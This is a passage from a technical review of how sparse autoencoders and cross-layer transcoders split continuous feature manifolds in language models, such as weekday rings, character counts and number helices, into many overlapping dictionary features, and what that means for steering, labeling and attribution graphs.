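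It would also mean that the result may not extend to TopK SAEs. Doubling the length of an activation doubles all its inner products with the reading directions, so the same *k* features remain the largest, apart from the effect of the offsets. A TopK encoder can therefore select features by angle at any intensity. Bhalla and colleagues plotted which dictionary feature responded most strongly at each point in the space around the weekday manifold. The TopK SAE divided that space by angle, whereas the L1 SAE divided it with straight cuts. Dalili and Mahdavi's experiment is consistent with this, since their TopK SAE used about 2*d* dictionary features only when *k* was large.

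### Checks on trained dictionaries

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the bad regime, because nobody knows the true frequencies of a model's features or the shapes of most of its manifolds. They did look for one symptom of heavy tiling, which should leave many dictionary features with almost parallel neighbors. For example, when 24 directions are evenly spaced on a circle, adjacent ones have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

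In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest-neighbor features were more similar than random directions would be, but few were nearly parallel. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbor whose similarity was above 0.97. In the one the researchers examined more closely, each of those neighbors was dead, meaning it was never active in over 250 million tokens. Many of the features with these dead neighbors responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wondered whether training had begun to tile some manifold with features and then shut down those that came too close together.

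An SAE trained on InceptionV1 had many more near-parallel neighbors. Those could simply be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

The test is good at detecting finely tiled curves but much worse at detecting manifolds with many dimensions. If 10,000 directions are spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions, the nearest neighbors are still roughly 35° apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. A low β is associated with this kind of manifold, so the Gemma results don't rule out the bad regime.

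Overall scaling curves don't answer this question either. Zaher and colleagues fitted them to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. About five-sixths of the way through the models, the error followed a power law whose exponent was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 reported for one layer of GPT-4. But in the allocation model, the exponent for the whole SAE is the smaller of α and β, and we can't tell from the curve which one that is.

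The exponents varied from layer to layer, and the curvature of the activations alone explained 93% of that variation in the 9B model. But Zaher and colleagues think curvature acts mostly by raising the floor, and they measured the geometry of each layer's activations as a whole, not of individual features. The result is therefore not clear evidence for β, even though α concerns only frequencies.

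#### Dictionaries of different sizes

Gurnee and colleagues tested this more directly by training dictionaries of several sizes on Haiku to see whether the larger ones cut a known manifold, the character count, more finely. All of them learned features with very similar tuning curves, which widened gradually toward higher counts. The features' writing directions were also fairly consistent and showed the same ringing. The researchers conclude that the bad regime, in which larger dictionaries keep cutting the manifold more finely, does not occur here. They suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the other features tile the curve.

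This is more stable than the allocation model predicts, even in its good regime. With β = 2 and α = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as large should put about three times as many features on each manifold. The loss on the character count must therefore level off sooner than a power law would. Varying intensity could be the reason, and for a six-dimensional subspace 2*d* is 12, close to the ten features that Gurnee and colleagues found. But the features in a basis would be active over much of the line, while these have local tuning curves, with only two or three active at a time. The SAE experiments with varying radius produced a different kind of solution, so they don't fully explain this one.

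Some features did split along another variable. Three features in one dictionary were all active at about 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at every line width, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly when the boundary was near. So even a stable tiling of one variable can break up further when it occurs in combination with others.

The character count is a favorable case because it is a single curve and its β should be high. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares dictionaries much more broadly, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features trained on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. The theory predicts such matches because a growing dictionary should keep the most common features and add rarer ones, as in the version of the allocation model where every feature is either present or absent.

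The SAEs also did well on nested concepts, such as regions within countries or groups of species. As the dictionary grew, narrower concepts sometimes replaced a broad one, which then returned in a still larger dictionary. This kind of splitting therefore doesn't necessarily get steadily worse as dictionaries grow.

If large dictionaries used most of their additional features to divide common manifolds again, fewer of the old features should have survived. Their survival is evidence against the worst version of the problem, at least for these two models. But the theory assumes that all features are one-dimensional, and many of the 30% of features without a match in every larger SAE could come from manifolds that each dictionary divides differently.

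## What trained sparse autoencoders do with manifolds

The training loss favors tiling, but training doesn't always reach the lowest possible loss, so only measurements can show how trained SAEs represent manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs on artificial data with known manifolds and then on Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the Llama SAEs preserve the manifolds' shapes but spread each manifold over many overlapping dictionary features.

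### Activations as sums of manifolds

Their starting point is a model of activations called an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal M_i$$

Each $\mathcal M_i$ is a smooth, bounded curve or surface in activation space, *A* is the small set of manifolds present on the current token, and $m_i$ is a point on manifold *i*. An activation might be the sum of a point on the weekday ring and a point on the temperature curve. If every manifold is a straight ray, the equation reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

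This model is close to the multidimensional superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues. Their version limits how much the subspaces overlap, while this one describes the shape inside each subspace in more detail. This model has no separate term for intensity, so a manifold whose intensity can vary must include intensity among its coordinates. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to define what it would mean for an SAE to capture a manifold, and they don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

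### Capture, shattering and dilution

Let $f_i(m)$ be the activation of dictionary feature *i* at a point *m*, let $d_i$ be its writing direction, and let *q* be the manifold's ambient dimension. The SAE captures the manifold at precision ε if there is one fixed group *S* of at most *q* features such that

$$\Big\| m - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \text{ on the manifold}$$

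The group must be small, and the same group must work everywhere on the manifold.

Tiling fails this test in one of two ways. In shattering, different regions of the manifold activate almost entirely different features. In dilution, several features are active at each point and neighboring points share many of them, but no group of *q* features covers the whole manifold. For the weekday cone, which has an ambient dimension of 3, the active features might be:

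| Regime | Features in total | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Shattering | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dilution | 14 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Under capture, the three features act as coordinates, and their relative activations determine the day. Under shattering, each feature has a simple meaning of its own. Under dilution, the features neither act as coordinates nor have simple individual meanings, and Bhalla and colleagues regard this as the real problem for interpretability. Reconstruction error can't distinguish capture, shattering and dilution, since each can reconstruct the manifold accurately.

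### When good reconstruction implies capture

Bhalla and colleagues also proved a theorem about when capture occurs. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat subspace *V* with *q* dimensions, and let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two writing directions in the dictionary. The theorem has three conditions:

- Some group *S* of exactly *q* writing directions spans *V*.
- μ < 1/(2*q* − 1).
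- The SAE's reconstruction error is at most λ everywhere on the manifold.

An idealized sparse decoder then captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ.

The first condition requires that the dictionary already contain a suitable basis, so the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find one. The second prevents other directions from substituting for those in the basis. For a plane, μ must be below 1/3, so the lines through any two writing directions must be more than about 70° apart. The third excludes SAEs that reconstruct the manifold badly.

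The second condition is very strict. It makes any 2*q* writing directions linearly independent, so *V* can't contain even one writing direction beyond the *q* in the basis. Yet Dalili and Mahdavi proved that adding such a direction can lower an L1-penalized loss. The theorem therefore describes dictionaries that have already avoided tiling and doesn't explain how an SAE would avoid it. The condition also covers the whole dictionary, so one pair of near-duplicates anywhere violates it.

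The decoder is "idealized" because the proof replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm finds the writing direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, refitting all the amounts at each step. A trained encoder makes a single pass, with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function, so it can't check what remains unexplained. The proof also considers points on one manifold at a time, whereas a real activation usually combines points from several.

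Matching pursuit can also use negative amounts of a feature, which SAEs can't. Two features with non-negative activations can reach only the wedge between their directions, so an SAE needs at least three directions in the plane of a ring centered on the origin to cover it. This violates the second condition and exceeds the two features that strict capture allows. The weekday cone avoids this problem because it lies to one side of the origin.

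### A test with 48 known manifolds

For the artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues used eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, centered all 48 on the origin, gave them the same average size and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points on four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 dictionary features on two million data points, setting the number of active features per data point between 3 and 25.

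Their main measure is restricted R². For a given manifold, they choose the feature whose writing direction explains the most variance, then the one that explains the most of the remaining variance, and so on up to *n* features. They set every other activation to zero, decode, and compare the result with the manifold's true contribution. A value near 1 with *n* close to the ambient dimension indicates that the features capture the manifold. They also count the features active on at least 10% of each manifold and measure how widely each feature's active points are spread.

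As the budget of active features grew, the SAEs passed through all three regimes. With very few active features, they shattered each manifold across unrelated groups of features, many of which also helped represent other manifolds. With an intermediate number, compact groups of features spanned the manifolds. With a large number, the SAEs entered the dilution regime, where redundant features were active at every point.

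The location of the middle regime is less certain. Restricted R² peaked at about four active features, and the only smaller budget tested was three. But the eight types have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so four manifolds together occupy 10 to 11 dimensions. With four active features, an SAE has only one for each manifold present, too few for a whole group to be active at once. Another measure, based on which features tend to be active together, separated the manifolds most cleanly at about 8 to 16 active features, and that range fits the definition of capture better.

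The test was also easier than a language model in that the 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so they could fit into 128 dimensions without superposition, although their random orientations make them overlap.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built a similar dataset with 64 straight and 64 curved features. In an ordinary TopK SAE, individual dictionary features recovered on average only 36% of the variance of the true features, which confirms that single dictionary features represent whole manifolds poorly.

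### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared the L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka architectures. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token, and Matryoshka arranges the dictionary in nested groups. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, usually with 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. The main analysis covered SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

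The manifolds came from nine sets of inputs, including 99 ages, 150 temperatures, 199 years and 420 combinations of a day and a time. Most sets used template sentences in which only one quantity varied.

Restricted R² kept rising as Bhalla and colleagues allowed more features, and it leveled off only well beyond the ambient dimension, so no group as small as that dimension was enough. Requiring nonnegative activations would at most double the number of features needed, but Bhalla and colleagues say that under dilution the total is often about ten times the ambient dimension.

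This is good evidence that compact capture isn't typical of these SAEs. But the published curve averages over manifolds and architectures, so it might not reveal a few manifolds that some SAEs do capture. The true contributions of Llama's manifolds are also unknown, so they can't be used for comparison. Some of the inputs, such as the 5,000 Wikipedia passages for sentence length, vary in many other ways, which could raise the number of features needed.

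The tuning curves show that, for calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the decade and others for the final digit. For example, 1987 might activate one feature for the 1980s and another for years ending in 7. Each final-digit feature responds to one year in every ten along the line of years, so these features don't tile the line in the usual sense. They resemble the period-10 circle that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers.

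Years may also not form a single manifold. In a list of consecutive years, the decade and the final digit are almost independent, so they would count as two features under Engels and colleagues' definition. If Llama also represents them as two features, an SAE that separates them is describing the model correctly rather than fragmenting a manifold.

### Each encoder assumes a geometry

Architectures differ in how they divide a manifold. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every encoder has built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. They analyze a feature's receptive field, the set of activations for which the feature is active.

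In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a feature is active when one weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. A TopK SAE activates only a fixed number of features, those with the largest weighted sums, so their receptive fields are wedges around the origin. Wedges suit concepts that differ in angle, but TopK assumes that all concepts need the same number of active features. This account matches how the L1 and TopK SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues divided the space around the weekday manifold.

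Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters closer to the origin than others, so that no straight line could separate the inner ones. They measured how well features detected a cluster using the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one.

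A second test used five clusters whose dimensions ranged from 6 to 126. TopK SAEs used the same number of features for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when that number exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other architectures adapted better.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose features respond to the distance from a learned point, called a prototype. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. But they worked mainly with concepts that exclude one another, and Bhalla and colleagues proved that prototypes work poorly when an activation is the sum of points on several manifolds. A prototype near the sum of "Monday" and "January" lies on neither ring. Covering every pair of day and month would take 84 prototypes, while representing days and months separately would take 19 features. On Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance.

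### Tiling, splitting and absorption

Researchers knew of two similar problems before they studied manifolds. The first is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" instead of "mathematics". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that one SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with uppercase L and another for tokens starting with lowercase l. They don't consider this very harmful, because both features are easy to recognize.

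Feature absorption, which they named, is harder to notice. It happens when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a straightforward dictionary would activate two features for it, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". An SAE can activate only the "short" feature if it adds the "starts with S" direction to that feature's writing direction. The general "starts with S" feature then stays inactive on that word.

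Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model where one feature occurred only with a more common one. They then found it in a real SAE, where a good detector of words starting with S (F1 of 0.81) did not activate on "short". The "short" feature activated instead, and ablating it strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. The ablation had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

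| | Underlying concept | What the dictionary features do |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling | Values along a continuum, such as temperature | Neighboring features take over from one another as the value changes |
| Splitting | A category with narrower kinds | Each feature covers one kind, in no particular order |
| Absorption | A general concept that a specific one implies | The general feature is silent where the specific one is active |

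All three can reduce the number of active features, so the same pressure toward sparsity can produce them together. One can test for tiling by varying the quantity and watching whether activity passes smoothly from one feature to the next. This test works poorly when the quantity takes only a few values. For example, seven features for the seven weekdays could be a shattered ring or a category split into its members, and one can't tell which from the features alone.

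The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku combine tiling with splitting. Their tuning curves tile the count, but three of the features that Gurnee and colleagues found cover the same stretch of the line and respond differently to line width, which is splitting by context. But line width is also continuous, so the three could be uneven tiles on a surface whose two coordinates are count and width. They don't show complete absorption by line width, because one of them stays active at every width.

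### Can manifolds explain other failures of SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues propose that manifolds explain three well-known problems with SAEs: different training runs learn different features, steering with single features is unreliable, and automatic labels are often poor. They tested only part of the first explanation and inferred the other two from the geometry.

#### Unstable dictionaries

If many sets of directions can represent a manifold equally well, different SAEs may learn different sets. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs using optimal transport, a method that finds the best overall match between two collections of vectors. The writing directions matched poorly, as did the activations on random text, but the activations matched well on inputs from a known manifold. The explanation predicts this, but the good match is also expected of any two SAEs that reconstruct the manifold accurately,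 because both must preserve its shape. The comparison also included different architectures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining the same SAE.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied that effect by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. The features that almost never reappeared still occupied similar subspaces from one SAE to the next, which supports the general idea that SAEs divide the same region in different ways.

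It is weaker evidence that manifolds cause the instability. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space, far more than a few circles and curves would span. The matching rule would also miss most instability on a ring. If two SAEs each place four or more evenly spaced directions around the same circle, every direction in one lies within 45° of a direction in the other, however the two sets are rotated. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.707, so every direction counts as reappearing. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, and that removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

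#### Brittle steering

To steer a model with an SAE, researchers add a feature's writing direction to the activations. On a manifold, this can move the activation off the curve. Suppose the days lie on a ring of radius 1 and the activation is at Monday. Adding one unit of the Thursday direction gives a vector that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and has a length of only 0.45. Adding three units gives a vector that points close to Thursday but is more than twice as long as it should be. No amount of the Thursday direction gives an ordinary Thursday activation unless the researcher also removes the Monday vector.

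Bhalla and colleagues showed that moving between the averages for different values changes Llama's output smoothly, but they didn't compare this with steering by single features. Other studies provide indirect evidence about that comparison. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the number and closeness of a feature's neighbors in the dictionary partly predicted how much steering it needed, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. But on Qwen3-8B, these measures predicted only whether a feature could steer the model at all. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combinations of similar features.

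Both results fit the manifold explanation, but ordinary feature splitting also produces similar neighbors. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes several nearly identical coffee features in one layer, some of which had no effect until the researchers multiplied the steering strength by 10 or more. Coffee is not an obvious continuous quantity, so manifolds are unlikely to account for every case of brittle steering. A direct test of the explanation would compare features that tile a known manifold with equally common features that don't.

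#### Incomplete labels

To label a feature automatically, researchers usually give a language model some text that activates it and ask for a description. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the Llama study, gives two such labels from the temperature manifold, "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels are reasonable, but neither indicates that the two features belong to the same scale.

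Gurnee and colleagues had more serious trouble with Haiku. They found dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks and couldn't clearly tell them apart by reading examples. They learned what each feature measured only by testing the features on text with controlled line lengths. This is direct evidence that tiling can prevent researchers from labeling features by reading examples, though it is only one case. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure whether features on manifolds receive worse labels than other features.

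## Why a cross-layer transcoder splits one concept into many similar features

SAEs describe what a model's activations contain. To trace how one dictionary feature influences another, researchers more often use transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the output of MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with diagrams called attribution graphs. Like an SAE, a CLT has a sparsity penalty that favors tiling. Its training target also favors dividing a manifold, because that target is the output of the MLP layers, not the activations in which the manifold lies.

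### A sparse stand-in for the MLP layers

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that MLP layer ℓ reads, and let $y^\ell$ be that layer's output. The CLT has a separate set of dictionary features for each layer, with activations

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

Each feature reads at only one layer, but it has one writing direction for that layer and another for every later layer. In a 20-layer model, a feature at layer 5 has 16 writing directions. The CLT's estimate of an MLP output adds up the contributions of all features at that layer and earlier ones:

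$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is a vector that joins all of feature *i*'s writing directions end to end, and *c* is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features. If the quantity in brackets is 2, the penalty is 0.96λ, and doubling the activation adds only 0.04λ. Splitting the original 2 equally between two features raises the penalty to 1.52λ, whereas an L1 penalty would stay the same.

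The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of the smaller model's MLP layers with this CLT, the combined model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. They left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.

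Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to several layers, which removes the duplication of similar features across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the CLT represented the whole chain with features in layer 1. But writing to several layers does not merge features that read at the same layer and respond to neighboring values of one quantity.

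### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues run the model and record its attention patterns, which specify how much weight each token gives to every earlier one. They hold constant these patterns and the factors by which normalization rescales each vector. They also add the CLT's reconstruction errors back in as constants, so the outputs exactly match the original model's on that prompt.

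With those parts frozen, every step from one feature's activation to the next feature's encoder is linear. The influence of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is then a single number:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{enc,t}$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ represents all the linear routes from layer ℓ at the source's token to the target's layer and token, including those through the frozen attention heads. JumpReLU compares the sum of all the influences on a feature with its threshold.

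The graph's nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the candidate output tokens. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### The argument for fragmentation

The case that a CLT will break up manifolds has three premises and a conclusion:

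1. Each feature is a thresholded linear readout of the residual stream.
2. The loss rewards matching the MLP outputs with few active features.
3. Nothing in the loss rewards keeping the geometry of a manifold.
4. If an MLP layer computes a smooth function of position on a manifold, the cheapest way to match it is therefore with many local features, each covering a short stretch.

The encoder equation makes each feature a thresholded readout, but a threshold alone doesn't make a feature local. On a straight line, it can only separate values above a cutoff from values below it, whereas on a curve it can select a stretch, which ripples make shorter. For example, a feature that requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 responds within about 73° of its own direction on a plain circle, but only within about 55° on the rippled five-dimensional circle used to model Haiku's character count. The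 model's own neurons also apply a nonlinear function to weighted sums, so they can be local for the same reason, and some local features in a transcoder may be copies of them.

Matching an MLP's output can take more features than reconstructing its input. Suppose, as an artificial example, that an MLP layer reads an angle θ from one circle and writes the angle 2θ onto another. If only one feature is active at a time, each feature covers an arc of the input that maps to an arc twice as long in the output. With many features, the mean squared error is about four times that of an SAE of the same size on the input circle, so the transcoder needs twice as many features for the same accuracy. Four features can represent a circle exactly in an SAE, but they aren't enough here, because between two neighboring axes they can produce only a linear function of position. They would be enough if the MLP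 layer only rotated the circle. Local features are therefore most needed where the MLP's function is most nonlinear.

The premise about geometry comes from a review of circuit tracing, in which Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because their training encourages them to preserve information but not geometry. This is too strong as a claim about outputs, because accurate reconstructions trace the right curve, so the writing directions must contain enough information to produce it. But the list of features doesn't record which ones are neighbors, and an attribution graph shows each feature as a separate node.

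The premise is more accurate for manifolds in the CLT's input. For example, attention heads build most of the curve that represents character count in Haiku. A CLT would have to match what the MLP layers compute from that curve, but it wouldn't have to rebuild the part attention contributed.

The conclusion also requires that training find the solution with the lowest loss, and there is evidence that it often doesn't. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting points. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other. In the TopK transcoders, many features had hardly moved from their random starting directions, which suggests that training had not fully optimized them. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however,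 most of the active features had moved a long way.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found direct evidence that transcoders copy neurons. They call a dictionary feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both closely match those of one MLP neuron. In the later layers of the models they studied, neuron features often accounted for at least half of all feature activations. They then searched layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B for features that peak at particular character counts. Seven of the eight clearest followed the tuning curve of a single neuron, and most of those seven also met the stricter definition of a neuron feature.

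In this case, neurons in the MLP layer had already divided the character count into ranges, and the transcoder's features mostly copied that division. The sparsity argument explains why describing the count this way incurs a low sparsity penalty, but it isn't needed to explain where the ranges came from. The model itself contains both the curve in the residual stream and the separate neurons that read it.

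### Why the pieces are hard to tell apart

Neighboring tiles can have similar writing directions, which limits how much their effects can differ. If two writing directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.97, their effects on any later feature can differ by at most about a quarter of the length of that feature's reading direction. The limit rises to about three quarters at a similarity of 0.71, which is the similarity between neighbors when eight directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Nearly parallel pairs were rare in the Gemma Scope SAEs that Michaud and colleagues examined, so such pairs are probably not the usual source of confusion.

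Reading the text that most strongly activates each feature often doesn't help either. Gurnee and colleagues needed synthetic text to discover that Haiku's line-break features respond to different numbers of characters since the last line break, because a reader doesn't notice that count in an ordinary passage.

The dictionary in the line-break work was a weakly causal crosscoder, not a CLT. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), features in this type of crosscoder, like those in a CLT, read at one layer and write to that layer and later ones. But a crosscoder reconstructs activations, whereas a CLT reconstructs MLP outputs. The line-break results are therefore good evidence about sparse dictionaries in general, but only indirect evidence about CLTs.

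Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with a cross-layer transcoder. They mislabeled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it detects the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit the examples, because a number ending in 5 followed in each. They also had trouble distinguishing features that estimate the size of a sum at different levels of precision. They could correct these mistakes only because they could test every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They expect the problem to be worse for a concept like refusal, which has no such complete set of inputs.

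The third difficulty is that different features can play the same role on a given prompt. In one experiment, an 18-layer model smaller than Haiku had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three promoted the same later features, because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. An experimenter who removed only one could easily underestimate the group's importance, since the other two would still be active.

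### Lookup tables where other work finds a helix

The main evidence that transcoders hide geometry comes from addition. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found several parallel paths in its attribution graph. One path computes the last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and all the paths together produce 95.

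They tested the paths by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the features for the final 6 made the model confidently answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, though 6 + 6 would have given 92. Reversing the lookup features spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. The digit path therefore affects the output, although the graph doesn't predict every result exactly.

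Kantamneni and Tegmark, by contrast, found that other models represent numbers on a helix and seem to add them by combining rotations. The review of circuit tracing uses this contrast as its example of shattering. It also calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes *x* + *y*.

#### One readout of two circles

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because a single thresholded readout of two circles can act as a lookup table. Suppose the model stores the last digit of each number on a circle with period 10, and a feature reads

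$$r(a,b)=\cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10}+\cos\frac{2\pi(b-9)}{10}$$

For 36 and 59, the result is 2, the highest possible value. It falls to 1.81 if one of the last digits is off by one, and to 1.62 if both are. With a threshold of 1.9, the feature responds only when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. With a threshold of 1.5, it responds to nine pairs of last digits, whose sums end in anything from 3 to 7. Covering every pair at the 1.9 threshold would take a hundred features, one for each pair. The graph for a single prompt shows the active pair but not the circles that all hundred features share.

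Ameisen and colleagues also explain why some step of this kind is necessary. Before the threshold, a feature's response to two numbers is a contribution from the first plus a contribution from the second, apart from a constant. For any numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*, it follows that

$$f(x,y)+f(z,w)=f(x,w)+f(z,y)$$

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that detects every sum of 5 would respond to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so it would also wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore can't detect a sum in general, so the model first needs features that respond to narrower combinations of inputs.

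The same restriction applies to an ordinary MLP neuron, so lookup features need not be an artifact of the CLT. GPT-J, where the evidence for the helix is most complete, has ordinary neurons, so its MLP layers must build the products in the trigonometric identities from many thresholded sums. This may be why Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate a multiplication step. Llama and Gemma models have gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums and can in principle avoid the restriction, so there is less reason to expect lookup tables in those models on these grounds.

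Results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a transcoder can preserve the periodic structure. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that do addition in this model, in groups with different periods. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for these neurons in three public transcoders. When they removed the contributions of those features, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The features responded to the two numbers in grid patterns like those of the neurons. A weaker set of features, less similar to the neurons, had no strong effect on the answers.

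GPT-2 provides better evidence that a CLT can split a computation into finer pieces than the model does. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones for a wide range of starting years. But in tests with other starting years, some CLT features contributed to the answer over a much narrower range, one only from 1706 to 1714 and another only for 1711.

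Goodfire compares such features to special-case lookups and suggests studying how they relate to the number helix. The comparison with the neurons isn't entirely fair, because Goodfire chose the features using only the 1711 prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. In ordinary text, the feature that contributed only for 1711 also responded to other numbers. Some of the most influential features hardly depended on the starting year.

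For Haiku's addition, the lookup features are probably a real part of the computation, and the graph omits whatever geometry they read from. Ameisen and colleagues regard the CLT features as high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method. They also found some features that waves don't describe well, such as one for sums beginning with 95, so the helix account is incomplete too. Nobody has established that Haiku represents numbers on the same helix as GPT-J. GPT-2's narrow-range features are more likely to be products of the CLT, since the known neurons respond more broadly.

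### A hundred interactions or one rotation

The line-breaking mechanism in Haiku shows how much fragmentation can complicate an explanation. Suppose ten features represent the current position in the line and ten represent the line width. Let $f_i$ and $g_j$ be their activations, and let $p_i$ and $w_j$ be their writing directions. Ignoring other inputs and normalization, the score that a boundary head gives to the previous line break is

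$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} f_i\,g_j\;\left(p_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,w_j\right)$$

Describing this head in terms of features takes a table of up to 100 interactions. On any one prompt, only two or three features in each set are likely to be active, so between four and nine entries matter. A different position or width uses different entries. Haiku's boundary heads usually come in groups of about three, so describing a group takes up to 300 interactions.

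In terms of manifolds, each head performs a single rotation, and a group of three heads needs only three offsets. The 100 entries in a head's table are also not independent. If the ten position features all lie in the six-dimensional count subspace, the table has a rank of at most 6, so six of its rows determine the rest. Its largest entries should also form a diagonal band, but only after someone has recognized both sets of features and put them in order.

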